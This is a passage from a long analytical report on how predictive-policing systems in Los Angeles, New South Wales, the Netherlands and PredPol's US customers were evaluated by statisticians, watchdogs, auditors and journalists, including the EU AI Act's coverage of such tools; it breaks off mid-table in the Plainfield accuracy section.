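The coalition kept campaigning against what followed. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *Reporting on the long shadow of the LAPD's data-driven policing programs*, the department soon repackaged its data tools as a new "data-informed" programme with a community focus. JSS's work on LASER covered only one area and went no later than 2012, but the inspector general's office is permanent and can review later systems. In July 2026 the office published a review of the department's automated licence-plate readers, summarised on the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Archived OIG Reports* page. Staff examined two months of use in 2025, including the effect on arrests and recovered cars, and the rules for sharing the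 data.

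## New South Wales: one official study of crime and another of the people targeted

In Los Angeles, the consultants who measured LASER's effect on crime had helped to design the programme. In New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, the government's crime statisticians measured a similar programme's effect on crime, and a separate watchdog examined how police treated the young people they had targeted. Neither assessor belonged to the police, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

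New South Wales police introduced the Suspect Target Management Plan (STMP) in the early 2000s to stop likely offenders from committing further crimes. Steve Yeong's *An Evaluation of the Suspect Target Management Plan* (2020), a study for the state's Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, found that property crime by people on the plan fell in the year after they were placed on it. The *Operation Tepito Final Report* (2023) by the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, which oversees the police, concluded that the plan's use on under-18s was, or may have been, "unreasonable, unjust, oppressive or improperly discriminatory".

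### How police chose people

Like Chicago's scores, the plan targeted people rather than places, but software played a smaller part in choosing them. From 2005 to 2020, any officer could nominate someone. Local staff rated the person's risk as extreme, high, moderate or low, based on their criminal record, addictions and associates, and local police then met to decide whether to put them on the plan. The rating only informed that decision, and people in any of the four categories could be included. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Legal organisations remain concerned about the impact of secret policy on children* notes that some of the young people on the plan had a low or medium rating, and that police had never charged some of them with any offence.

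A new version in November 2020 added a scoring tool, the Crime Severity Index. It used a national ranking of offences by seriousness and subtracted each offence's rank from 185. Murder, ranked first, scored 184, and common assault, ranked 30th, scored 155. The tool combined a person's charges from the past six months with other police records, which counted for less. A charge kept its full weight even if a court later dismissed it.

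One incident could also count several times, once as a police report and again for each charge. The police admitted this to the commission and said they allowed for it by showing local commands only people who scored over 400. But a higher threshold does not correct an inflated score. If each charge counts in full, three charges of aggravated robbery from a single incident add up to 474 (3 × 158), enough to put someone on the short list.

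Officers did not have to use the score. Of the 128 young people whose scores the commission found, 38 had fewer than 400 points and five had none. For 11 of those 38, the officer's written justification did not match the young person's charges. In a 2023 police survey, no intelligence officer relied on the score alone, and between a fifth and a third relied only on local knowledge. The tool suggested names, but officers chose whom to put on the plan, so an audit of the software alone would have missed most of the selection process.

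The plan gave police no new legal powers. Officers were to use their existing powers more often on the people they had chosen, by stopping and searching them, visiting them at home, checking that they kept to their bail conditions and ordering them to move on. Yeong points out that, unlike most focused deterrence programmes, the plan did not offer more help from social services or involve the local community.

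### What happened to crime

Yeong had court records from 1996 to 2019 and a police list of everyone on the plan. The main analysis covers 10,106 people whom police added between May 2005 and September 2018. They were 26 years old on average and had been to court almost ten times, and about 27 per cent were under 18. Yeong compared each person's proven offences in the 12 months before they went on the plan and the 12 months after, using the equation

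$$y_{ipt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \mathit{Post}_{ipt} + \gamma X_{it} + \lambda_{pt} + u_{ipt}$$

$y_{ipt}$ is 1 if person $i$, in police area $p$, commits at least one of the chosen offences in the 12 months from time $t$, and 0 otherwise. $\mathit{Post}_{ipt}$ is 1 once the person is on the plan. $X_{it}$ covers personal details such as age and criminal record, $\lambda_{pt}$ covers differences between police areas and years, and $u_{ipt}$ is random error. The coefficient of interest, $\beta_1$, is the change in the probability of offending once someone is on the plan.

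| Share of people with at least one in 12 months | Everyone: before | Change (points) | Under 18: before | Change (points) | Aboriginal people: before | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime | 39.3% | −6.2 | 59.4% | −12.1 | 44.5% | −4.6 |
| Serious violent crime | 5.0% | No clear change | 13.3% | −2.9 | 5.2% | No clear change |
| Prison sentence | 18.9% | +9.2 | 13.1% | +6.8 | 22.4% | +10.0 |

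Violent crime fell only among under-18s, while the risk of prison rose by about half for all ages. The first version of Yeong's study, from October 2020, reported no such rise for under-18s because it counted youth detention as a community penalty. The bureau published a corrected version in February 2021.

### Whether the plan caused the fall

Recorded crime depends partly on how hard police look for it, so Yeong counted only homicide, serious assault, robbery, theft, car theft and break-ins, which victims usually report. This excludes most offences that police discover themselves, but police still have to identify the offender. They were watching people on the plan closely and probably solved more of their burglaries, which would make any fall in their offending look smaller than it was.

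Under a separate version of the plan for domestic violence, the share of the 1,028 targets with a proven domestic violence offence fell from 72 to 42 per cent. But police told the men that they were on the plan, and Yeong warned that some may have pressed their victims not to report further violence, in which case the figures would overstate the fall in offending.

The timing of selection is a bigger problem. Police put people on the plan when they have recently been in trouble, and offending often falls after such periods anyway. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 40 per cent chance of committing a burglary in any year, and police list the 400 who did so last year. About 160 of them will commit one next year, so the group's rate will fall from 100 to 40 per cent even if police do nothing.

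Yeong's graphs have this shape, with offending rising until the day people went on the plan and then dropping sharply. Yeong accepted that the estimates therefore do not show cause and effect, but argued that they probably understate the plan's benefit because offending had kept rising despite ordinary punishments. This argument is weak because lining up thousands of people by the date police picked them would produce a rise before that date even if the plan did nothing.

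According to the study's appendix, the share of people committing one of the chosen offences fell by 8.3 percentage points before any adjustment, or by 4.1 points if the three months on either side of the start date are left out. For under-18s, a comparison over two years that leaves out the six months on either side shows no fall, with 49.0 per cent offending before and 49.1 per cent after. A plan that worked for a few months and then wore off would produce the same figures, and teenagers might have offended more as they grew older. Even so, the large fall for young people depends heavily on the months around the start date.

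Yeong also tried to build a control group from more than 1.3 million other people in the court database. The people who matched best on age and criminal record offended far less than those on the plan. Taken literally, this would mean the plan raised the probability of offending by 24 percentage points. Yeong reasonably rejected this reading, because police also knew about addictions and associates that the court data did not include. But the same records produced a fall of 6 points or a rise of 24, depending on the comparison.

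The study's claim that the plan worked by deterring people rather than locking them up is also weakly supported. About 87 per cent of the fall came from people who spent no more than a month in custody in the following year. But people who stop offending are less likely to go to prison, so this group would include many who had stopped for reasons unrelated to the plan.

Ian Watson concluded, in a critique that BOCSAR published on its own website, that the evaluation's methods were too weak to allow any reasonable assessment of the plan's results. The bureau replied to Watson and two other critics in *Response to comments on 'An evaluation of the Suspect Target Management Plan'* (2021). Watson seems right about whether the plan caused those results. The evaluation does establish that the people police chose were, as a group, committing a lot of crime, which answers the suspicion that officers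 were mostly picking on harmless people, though it doesn't establish this for each person.

### What the commission found in the files

The commission's investigation, Operation Tepito, began in June 2018. The year before, *Policing Young People in NSW* (Sentas and Pandolfini, 2017), a report for a network of youth lawyers and academics, had described young people's experiences of the plan. UNSW's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* (2023) reports that Vicki Sentas, a co-author of the 2017 report, said police had targeted children as young as 10 and 12. The police later objected that the 2017 report used old and second-hand material and included cases where it was unclear whether the person had been on the plan. The plan's rules were not public at the time.

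The commission could check police records. LECC's *Operation Tepito Interim Report* (2020) covered all 429 under-18s whom police put on the plan in the two years from August 2016. The police accepted all 15 of its recommendations and rewrote the plan. The commission then examined the 133 under-18s who were on the new version in its first six months, and followed their records until February 2022.

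Officers searched 84 of the young people a total of 457 times and found nothing illegal in 415 of those searches. Fifteen young people accounted for 60 per cent of the searches. In New South Wales, an officer who wants to search someone without a warrant or an arrest generally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the person is carrying something such as drugs, a weapon or stolen goods. The commission read 62 of the officers' written accounts and judged that 24 of the searches probably did not meet the legal test. In ten cases, officers appeared to have relied heavily on the person being on the plan.

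The police replied that the commission should also have checked officers' notebooks and body-camera footage. The commission answered that police rules require the written accounts to be detailed enough to withstand outside scrutiny, and that the police had produced no notebook or video that contradicted its reading. The 62 accounts were not a random sample, and the commission did not decide whether each search was unlawful. But an internal police audit in November 2021 had already found that 61 per cent of records of the use of police powers did not contain enough information to justify that use. The police kept applying the plan to young people for almost two years after the audit.

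Police visited 104 of the 133 young people at home, one of them 103 times in six months. Australian law lets anyone, including a police officer, walk up to a front door for a legitimate purpose such as speaking to the occupant, but they must leave if the occupant tells them to. No law gives officers a power to do an "STMP check", though one officer told a family, "we can do as many STMP checks as we want."

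A 17-year-old in state care had a plan that included a fitness programme and contact with his school. Police did not refer him to the programme, and recorded no contact with school or youth liaison officers. They visited his home 65 times in about four months, including 44 times after 9 p.m. In another case, the mother of a 15-year-old repeatedly complained of harassment after visits at times including 3.55 a.m. and 2.30 a.m. Officers came six more times after telling her that her son was coming off the plan.

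The police could not have judged from their own files whether the plan worked. Of the 457 searches, 340 were missing from the plan's case files, which officers were meant to use to review each person every three months. The reviews often consisted of one-word answers, and some officers counted an arrest or time in custody as a success.

Police had identified 64 of the 133 young people, or 48 per cent, as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, compared with about 4.5 per cent of the state's population aged 12 to 25. For the earlier group of 429, the commission put the share at 72 per cent and the police put it at 47 per cent. The commission had counted everyone whom police records flagged as possibly Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, while the police used a statistical method to settle inconsistent records. Because the commission's two reports used different counts, they do not show whether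 the share fell.

The score did not use Aboriginality, and the police argued that adding it to their checklist for young people would introduce bias. But the score did use charges, so any disparity in earlier policing would carry over into it, as in Chicago. The commission accepted that police were not the only cause of the gap, but criticised them for neither investigating the reasons for it nor trying to reduce it.

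### Why both studies can be right

The bureau studied whether people on the plan went on to commit fewer crimes, while the commission examined whether police had treated them lawfully and fairly. A fall in burglaries would not make a search without legal grounds lawful. The two studies also mostly covered different versions of the plan. The bureau's data ended before the 2020 rewrite, and only the commission's interim report overlapped with that data.

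In June 2023 the police complained that the commission had not consulted victims of crime or considered what would happen to offending if the plan ended. The commission replied that such an evaluation was a job for the police. This was a fair account of its role, but whether police conduct is reasonable depends partly on what it achieves. Taken at face value, Yeong's estimate for under-18s is about 0.5 fewer proven offences per person in the first year, or around 65 fewer across a group of 133. Someone could think this reduction justifies considerable intrusion, but it would hardly justify a visit at 3.55 a.m. or a search without legal grounds.

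Neither study could show whether the most intrusive tactics helped reduce crime. Yeong could not see what police planned for each person, and the commission saw the visits and searches but did not measure their effect on crime. So it is unknown whether a boy whom police visited 65 times committed fewer burglaries than one they visited five times. Yeong suggested adding social services to the plan in randomly chosen police areas to test whether they improved the results.

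### Powers, publication and the end of the plan

| | Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Law Enforcement Conduct Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the assessor? | Nobody in the police: the bureau is a state agency | Nobody: it opened the investigation itself after community concerns |
| Who paid? | The state | The state |
| What data could it see? | Its own court database and a police list of people on the plan; no plans for individuals | Police case files, search records, some body-camera footage and internal audits; no direct access to the scoring system |
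| Who could read the result? | Anyone | Parliament and the public |
| What changed? | The bureau corrected its figures on youth detention | Police rewrote the plan in 2020 and dropped it in 2023 |

Under a 2016 law, the commission served formal notices on the police for information and documents and reported directly to Parliament. The bureau's study mentions no such powers, and the bureau used information it held and information the police supplied.

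The commission's part in ending the plan is easier to trace than the effect of outside reviews in Chicago or Los Angeles. In May 2023 the commission sent the police a draft that recommended ending the plan for under-18s, because it no longer believed more training or new rules would fix the problems. The police offered another revised version of the plan, to start in July, and said only 40 young people were still on it. On 3 October they told the commission they had stopped using the plan on young people and would end it for adults in December. The commission published its final report later in October.

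The commission believed that the plan's use on young people amounted to "agency maladministration", the legal term for unlawful or seriously unfair conduct by the force. But it made no formal finding, because the police had already stopped using the plan on them. The lack of a finding may have helped bring the police to agreement, but it left young people without an official ruling on how police had treated them.

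LECC's *Operation Tepito* (2023), a short summary of the investigation, reports that the police were developing a replacement. The commission wanted the replacement to have proper records and a robust evaluation, and the police promised to consult the commission as they designed it. Some of the old tactics do not need a plan. LECC's *Our Reports* page lists a separate paper on whether police should carry out bail checks that no court has ordered.

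## The Netherlands: a national crime forecast, its auditors and European law

New South Wales police gave up their plan while a watchdog with legal powers was preparing to criticise it. The Dutch state auditor, which can also demand police records, criticised the Dutch police's crime forecast in May 2022. The police kept using it for another three and a half years, then dropped it because they no longer thought it worth repairing.

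The Crime Anticipation System (CAS) forecast crime by place, as PredPol did, but the police built it themselves. Dick Willems, an analyst with the Amsterdam police, designed it, and the force began testing it in 2013. It spread to the rest of the country in 2017.

### How the map was made

The final version is described in the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms. The software divided each local police team's area into squares 125 metres on a side. For each square it counted the incidents of one type of crime in or around the square over 12 weeks, and the known suspects of that type of crime who lived nearby. It then estimated the chance of another incident by logistic regression, a standard method for turning counts into a probability. In its simplest form, with only these two counts, the calculation is

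$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)}}$$

Here $x_1$ is the number of incidents, $x_2$ is the number of suspects, and the $b$ values are weights that the software calculates from past crimes. With invented weights of −6, 0.5 and 0.3, a square with two recent burglaries and no suspects nearby has a 0.7 per cent chance of another burglary. With five suspects nearby, the chance is 2.9 per cent, about four times as high.

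In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), which contains questions from members of the lower house of parliament and the government's replies, the justice minister argued that CAS was less likely to amplify police bias because it relied mainly on residents' reports of crime, which police activity did not determine. This is a reasonable point about burglary, but CAS also used data on suspects, and police probably identify more suspects in neighbourhoods they already watch closely. The minister also listed drug dealing, which police usually discover themselves, among the offences that CAS forecast.

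Earlier versions of CAS used far more data. VICE (2020) reported that the inputs had included the numbers of one-parent households, benefit recipients and "non-Western immigrants" in an area. By 2022 the minister could point to a published list of variables that did not include origin or nationality. CAS kept using neighbourhood statistics on income, age and household type until the end of that year.

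In later years the police made new maps once a week. Staff at each team's information desk combined them with other police information and recommended where to send officers, and supervisors used the result in briefings. *3 misverstanden over predictive policing*, on the trade site Website voor de politie, stresses that the team, not the software, decides what officers do. It gives the example of central Utrecht in spring 2018, when serious crime was falling but CAS and the ordinary crime figures both pointed to break-ins at car parks.

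### Four teams and no sign of fewer burglaries

Before introducing CAS nationally, the police tried it in four teams: Enschede, Groningen-Noord, Hoorn, and Hoefkade in The Hague. Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst (2017), researchers at the Dutch Police Academy, evaluated the pilot in *Predictive policing: lessen voor de toekomst*. Reinder Doeleman, who ran the Amsterdam information department where Willems worked, commissioned the study. He also saw the pilot as a way to introduce predictive policing outside Amsterdam.

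The pilot ran from mid-October 2015 to the start of February 2016 and dealt only with burglary. Every two weeks the teams received maps marking the riskiest 3 per cent of squares for each eight-hour block of the coming fortnight, along with an early forecast for six weeks ahead. The researchers interviewed staff, surveyed officers and compared crime from September to February with the same months a year earlier.

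Recorded burglaries fell by an average of 8.9 per cent a month in Enschede, 7.8 per cent in Groningen-Noord and 5.2 per cent in Hoorn, and rose by 8.6 per cent in Hoefkade. Nationally, they fell by 13.9 per cent, so all four teams did worse than the national trend. Total crime fell faster than the national figure in two of the four, but the researchers doubted that CAS was responsible. They found no indication of the effects the police expected.

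Mali and colleagues said that their design could not prove whether CAS had an effect. The pilot plan had proposed comparing each team with a similar area in the same year, but the researchers used the team's own previous year because areas differ in lasting ways. That left the national trend as the only check on what would have happened without CAS, and that trend included other teams that had already started using it. The six months they compared also included about ten weeks when the pilot was not running, which would dilute any effect.

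The process evaluation is more informative because it shows how little the maps changed police work. Groningen-Noord tried to move officers to the evening shifts, when the risk of burglary was highest. The planners refused to break the working-hours law, although the regional command had given permission, and officers cited their own rota agreements. Hoefkade gave officers a booklet of places and times, but it could rarely spare more than two people and often had nobody to spare. In Hoorn, neighbourhood officers wrote patrol orders that the shift coordinators often did not pass on. Enschede mostly mentioned the forecasts only at briefings.

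Information staff were supposed to work out why a square was risky, so that the team could choose a response other than an extra patrol. In practice they attached lists of past burglaries to the map, which confirmed the forecast without explaining it. They could not easily have done more, because nobody had told them which of the 83 variables in the pilot version mattered most.

Almost 80 per cent of the officers surveyed thought predictive policing was relevant to their work, but only 13 per cent would have missed the information if they had stopped receiving it. Some 34 per cent wanted to keep working with predictive policing, 21 per cent definitely did not, and the rest had no strong opinion.

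The strongest evidence for CAS was its accuracy, though this was measured in Amsterdam and not in the pilot. Mali and colleagues report that the marked squares there contained 13.5 per cent of burglaries, 4.5 times what chance would produce. Counting burglaries in adjoining squares raised the figure to 30.6 per cent, and an earlier analysis by Willems and Doeleman had put it at about 40 per cent. These larger figures are hard to interpret. Each square touches eight others, so if the marked squares were all far apart, they and their neighbours would cover 27 per cent of the city, and 30.6 per cent would be barely better than chance. Risky squares tend to cluster, so the true area was smaller, but the researchers did not know by how much.

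### Why the police went ahead

After finding no effect, Mali and colleagues wrote that the question was not whether the police should introduce predictive policing but how. Their reasons were that the development seemed almost impossible to stop, that staff at all levels wanted to continue, and that the disappointing results showed how much of the method's potential the police had left unused. They admitted that they shared the enthusiasm.

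The last reason is the strongest because, as in Shreveport, a programme that was only half delivered is a poor test of the idea behind it. But that justifies another trial with better delivery, not a national system. The argument that the technology was unstoppable would have justified buying any system, whether or not it worked.

CAS was also cheap and convenient. Because the police owned it, no data left the force, they could see and share the algorithm, and they were not tied to a supplier. In 2026, the justice minister said the main reason for using CAS had been that better information was expected to let teams direct their officers more precisely, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026).

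The police could have tested the system during the rollout by drawing lots to decide which teams received the maps first. The teams still waiting would have formed a control group of far more than four teams. The researchers did recommend recording what officers did in response to each forecast and feeding this back into the software. That record would have shown whether the patrols worked and whether they were distorting the data.

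Members of parliament had asked years earlier whether CAS had reduced burglary and what evidence there was. The minister answered their questions in February 2015 (Tweede Kamer, 2015).

### The Court of Audit looks at the controls

The Netherlands Court of Audit is an independent state body that examines how ministers spend public money and whether their policies work. It chooses its own subjects, and ministers must by law give it the records it needs. It cannot order anyone to stop using an algorithm, but it reports its findings to the ministers concerned and to both houses of parliament, whose members can question the government about them.

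The government had no basic standard for its algorithms, so the Court developed one in consultation with government organisations and published it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The standard covers who is responsible for an algorithm, the quality of the model and its data, privacy, access control, and ethics. The following year the Court applied it to nine algorithms already in use. It chose them for their effect on citizens and their risk, and to cover different areas of government. They included CAS and software that sends traffic fines to the right address.

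The Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and found that three met all the basic requirements. CAS was among the six that did not. The police fell short on several counts, and the Court singled out their failure to check the system for bias.

This finding concerns the police's controls. The Court did not test whether the forecasts treated neighbourhoods differently, and the minister later pointed out that it had reached its view without looking more deeply into the algorithm. The Court also found that the police used no variables that encouraged discrimination. But a suspect's address or a count of past incidents can stand in for a neighbourhood's ethnic make-up, as with gang labels in Los Angeles. The minister accepted that she could not rule out indirect discrimination.

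Within a week, on 25 May 2022, the members of parliament Mutluer and Van Baarle asked why the police were still using CAS. The minister replied on 29 June that she saw no need to switch the system off. She had asked the police to check the model and data for bias and to keep better records of such checks. The police were also working with the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam on a general method for detecting bias, and had decided to block some data on arrival instead of removing them later, as before.

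She argued in defence that the Court had rated 23 of the police's safeguards fully effective, and that most of the others existed but the police had not documented them well enough. She didn't say how many safeguards the Court had examined in total, so 23 could be most of them or a minority. Her point about documentation has some merit, since a force can check for bias properly and record the results badly, but an outsider cannot tell that force from one that never checked.

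She also told the Tweede Kamer that others had examined CAS before the Court. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security had read the code in 2021 and found it clear and easy to follow, and students and doctoral researchers had produced more than ten studies of CAS in four years. The inspectorate gave no opinion on the problems the Court raised. Four years later, despite these reviews, the minister's successor still could not say exactly what CAS contributed to police work.

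### The end of CAS

According to the register entry, the police decided to phase CAS out from 1 December 2025, after their own evaluation. They updated the entry on 12 December. Most people found out on 24 February 2026, when the newspaper NRC reported that the police had quietly abandoned the system, and another member of parliament sent the minister ten questions about it.

In his answers of 30 March, he said that CAS had helped some teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. The police had begun vetting algorithms more strictly about eighteen months earlier, and CAS no longer met their standards. They judged that correcting its faults would take more effort than it was worth.

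When asked how many residents the police had stopped or approached only because they were in a high-risk area, he gave no number. He replied that CAS never flagged individuals and that officers always need separate legal grounds to check someone. He accepted that the forecasts might have led to closer surveillance of some neighbourhoods. He wrote that the police had received no reports of actual discrimination, though Amnesty International had warned that CAS could absorb and reinforce existing prejudice. In his answers, he did not mention any result of the bias check his predecessor had requested.

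The Court's audit did not end CAS directly, but it may well have contributed by giving the police a list of faults to correct, since the cost of correcting faults finally led them to end the system. CAS also stopped using neighbourhood statistics at the end of the year in which the Court reported, after the police had promised to use less data. Neither assessor produced a good estimate of whether the forecasts prevented burglaries. If one had existed, the police could have decided to end CAS in 2017.

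### What the European ban covers

In 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the minister would restrict or ban such systems. The minister replied that the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, already did enough.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime solely by profiling the person or by assessing their personality traits. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

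The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. A force that acted only on a score like Chicago's would probably break the law, but the ban would probably allow the New South Wales plan, where the score was one reason among several. LASER's list might not count as AI, because analysts added up the points themselves.

Person-based systems that the Act does not ban generally fall into its high-risk class, which imposes duties on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Place-based forecasts appear to fall outside both the ban and the high-risk class. The high-risk list refers to the risk of a person offending or becoming a victim, whereas CAS scored map squares. The Dutch government had also maintained that CAS contained no AI. The law the minister cited as sufficient therefore probably would not have covered the system parliament was asking about.

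### The assessment and the register

The Act requires a public body to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a high-risk system. The body must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this will affect, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if that harm occurs. It must then send the results to the national authority that supervises such systems, which for the police is normally the data protection authority.

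The police would therefore assess their own tools, as under Selbst's scheme. But the Act does not require a public draft, or require anyone to measure afterwards whether crime fell or stops rose. A force that builds its own software, as the Dutch police did, also decides which risk class the tool belongs to, assesses it and uses it.

The Dutch experience suggests that letting organisations classify the risk of their own AI systems will be a problem. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that government organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. They had not weighed risks against benefits for more than half of their 433 systems. The police had 23 systems, more than any other organisation.

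Public bodies must also enter their high-risk systems in an EU database that anyone can search. Police, immigration and border agencies register theirs in a separate secure section, open only to the European Commission and the supervising authorities. These agencies don't have to include the summary of the rights assessment that other public bodies enter. New York's police, by contrast, must publish an impact statement for each surveillance tool.

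The case for secrecy is that offenders could use a public list to learn which tools to avoid and how. This is persuasive for some tools, such as software that looks for a particular pattern in bank payments. But people cannot challenge a score they do not know exists, and journalists, researchers and elected councils cannot ask about it. The supervising authority can, but it may have little time and no local knowledge. In Los Angeles, it was campaigners rather than regulators who forced the review.

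CAS is some evidence against a blanket rule. In April 2021 the police published the system's variables and an outline of its code in response to a freedom of information request. They kept using it for more than four and a half years, so they evidently did not think publication had ruined it. The weekly maps were the sensitive part, and a register entry need not include them.

The Netherlands' public Algorithm Register is more open than the EU's secure section will be, but in 2024 it contained only 5 per cent of the systems that the Court counted. The entry for CAS records that the police carried out a human rights assessment and reviewed the risks every year, but it gives no findings. In another police entry, for software that helps victims of online fraud file a report, the impact assessment field is blank.

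The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the amendments agreed in 2026 postpone the duties to 2 December 2027. The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. Only the ban was in force when the minister told the Tweede Kamer in March 2026 that no further measures were necessary.

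### Who assessed the Dutch system

| | Police Academy | Court of Audit | Rights assessment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the assessor? | The head of the police department that had built CAS | Nobody outside the Court | The police force itself |
| Who paid? | Public money, through the police's own academy | The state | The police force |
| What data could it see? | Crime records, interviews, a survey of officers, data from the system's designer | Records of the police's safeguards; it did not test the forecasts | Everything the force holds, with no duty to measure effects |
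| Who could read the result? | Anyone | Anyone; the Court sent it to both houses of parliament | The supervising authority |
| What changed? | The national rollout went ahead | The police promised a bias check and better records | Nothing yet |

The Dutch police still use a range of algorithms, from predictive models to image recognition, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas*. A Dutch law enforcement official quoted there in March 2026 called the national approach cautious and wanted each organisation to audit its own use of these tools.

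## Plainfield and Spain: assessments made without police consent

Unlike the Dutch Court of Audit, journalists and campaign groups rarely have a legal right to police records, so they work with what they can find, request or learn from the people affected. In the United States, The Markup, a non-profit technology newsroom, and the news site Gizmodo analysed millions of PredPol's forecasts that a reporter had found on an open server. Two years later The Markup tested the forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crime reports. In Spain, Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, worked with a foundation for survivors of domestic violence to examine VioGén, the interior ministry's system for scoring the risk that a man will attack a woman again after she reports him.

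PredPol's forecasts could send too many police to a neighbourhood, whereas a low VioGén score could leave a woman with too little protection.

### Who lived where PredPol forecast crime

Dhruv Mehrotra, a Gizmodo journalist, set up his own search engine and first used it to search for "PredPol", according to The Markup's *Investigations and Tools*. The search led him to a cloud storage account without a password, where PredPol kept its reports for the Los Angeles police and dozens of other customers.

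Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021) describes how the reporters narrowed 7.8 million forecasts for 70 places to 5.9 million for 38 city and county forces, dated between February 2018 and January 2021. They dropped customers that were not US police forces, including one that forecast oil theft in Venezuela and another that forecast protests in Bahrain. They also dropped forces with less than six months of forecasts, and any forecast dated outside a force's contract.

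The Markup's reporters assigned each forecast to a census block group, a cluster of blocks with 600 to 3,000 residents (The Markup, 2021). Block groups are much larger than PredPol's 500-foot boxes, but they were the smallest areas with recent figures on race and income. They ranked each jurisdiction's block groups by number of forecasts and compared the residents of the top 5 per cent with those of the whole jurisdiction.

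| Group | Jurisdictions, out of 38, where the group's share was higher in the most-targeted areas than overall |
|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 |
| Latino residents | 21 |
| Asian residents | 13 |
| White residents | 8 |
| Households with incomes up to $45,000 | 27 |
| Households with incomes above $200,000 | 8 |

The headline figure was that Black or Latino residents had a higher share in 32 of the 38 jurisdictions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to count any place where either group was over-represented. If forecasts were unrelated to race, each group would by chance be above its overall share in roughly half the jurisdictions, and at least one of the two would be in about three-quarters, or 28 or 29. The results for White residents and poorer households are better evidence, because counts of 8 and 27 are further from 19, half the jurisdictions, than chance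 would usually produce.

Counting boxes by block group can also obscure where they fell. The reporters checked 46 mostly White block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census, and in 36 of them the boxes fell most often on blocks with more Black or Latino residents. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes covered places such as shopping-centre car parks, and the method attributed them to the richer, Whiter neighbourhoods around them.

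### Residents or reported crime

Surya Mattu of The Markup, who worked on the analysis, acknowledged in an interview with the newsletter Numlock News that crime is not spread equally across a city. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, went further, saying that the areas with more boxes were those where residents reported more crime, and that the software had no information about who lived there.

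The reporters replied with federal survey data, which they describe in The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). White victims of violence are less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more report crimes 12 per cent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. The software can magnify this small gap because it marks only the highest-scoring boxes. Suppose two blocks each have 100 burglaries a year, and victims report 50 in one and 44 in the other. If the police have time for only one box, the software will send them to the first block on most days.

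A fair test of MacDonald's claim would compare each area's share of forecasts with its share of the crimes that residents reported. The reporters had no records that separated those crimes from offences that officers found, so their analysis shows who lived in the areas where crime was forecast, but not whether the forecasts were out of proportion to crime.

PredPol's founders had already calculated in 2018 that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They devised a version that spread patrols more evenly but matched later crime reports less well. MacDonald said the company had not given the study to its customers or changed the software, because the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. This is a serious argument if patrols protect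 people, but the company had not shown that its forecasts prevented more crime than an analyst's map.

MacDonald also called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete" but did not explain what was missing. One error he named was that some forecasts dated from after a force's contract had ended, but the reporters had already removed these. The other was that police in Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts and so received repeated forecasts. The reporters kept those because the police had received them. One block group there, with 1,810 residents, had 12,187 forecasts in nearly two years. MacDonald did not dispute that the reports came from PredPol. He offered the reporters free use of the software on public crime data if they dropped the data they had, and stopped answering when they declined.

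Only 13 of the 38 forces replied, and 11 of those said they no longer used the software. The Decatur police in Georgia said they liked it. The Elgin police in Illinois were the only force to express concern about the racial pattern, which their deputy chief compared to "policing bias-by-proxy".

### Arrests that nobody could trace to a forecast

The reporters made more than 100 public records requests for arrests, stops, uses of force and the time officers spent in the boxes. Most forces refused. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, the areas with the most forecasts had more arrests per resident than the rest of the jurisdiction, but arrests there were no more common on forecast days than on other days. This suggests PredPol mostly marked areas that police already visited often.

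A case in Elgin shows how little outsiders could establish about individual arrests. Over 29 months PredPol made 2,900 forecasts for Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex. Police arrested Jonathan King there for trespassing while he was waiting to give his partner, Brianna Hernandez, money for their children. She says the arrest led to an eviction notice. The arrest coincided with a forecast, but the deputy chief said that other police programmes at the complex, not the software, had brought officers there. Without a record of why the officer came, nobody outside the force could check his account.

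### What counted as a match in Plainfield

Plainfield was the only force to release more than a couple of days of patrol records. Police there logged visits to 129 of the 23,760 boxes the software marked between 25 February and 18 December 2018. The reporters at first assumed the records were incomplete, and learned only at the end of their 2021 investigation that the low figure was correct because officers had hardly used the software.

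This made Plainfield a good place to test accuracy, because patrols could hardly have deterred the crimes that the software forecast. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that The Markup still left out the 129 boxes that officers visited, in case a patrol had deterred an offender. Leaving out visited boxes would not work in a city where officers followed the map. If they skipped the boxes they thought were quiet, the boxes left in the test would contain less crime than the full set, and the forecasts would look less accurate than they were.

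The Markup counted a forecast as a match if somebody reported a crime of the forecast type within a 600-by-600-foot square during the forecast shift of about 11 hours. It used larger squares than PredPol's to allow for imprecise addresses, and this favoured the software.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts tested | 5,722 | 10,141 |
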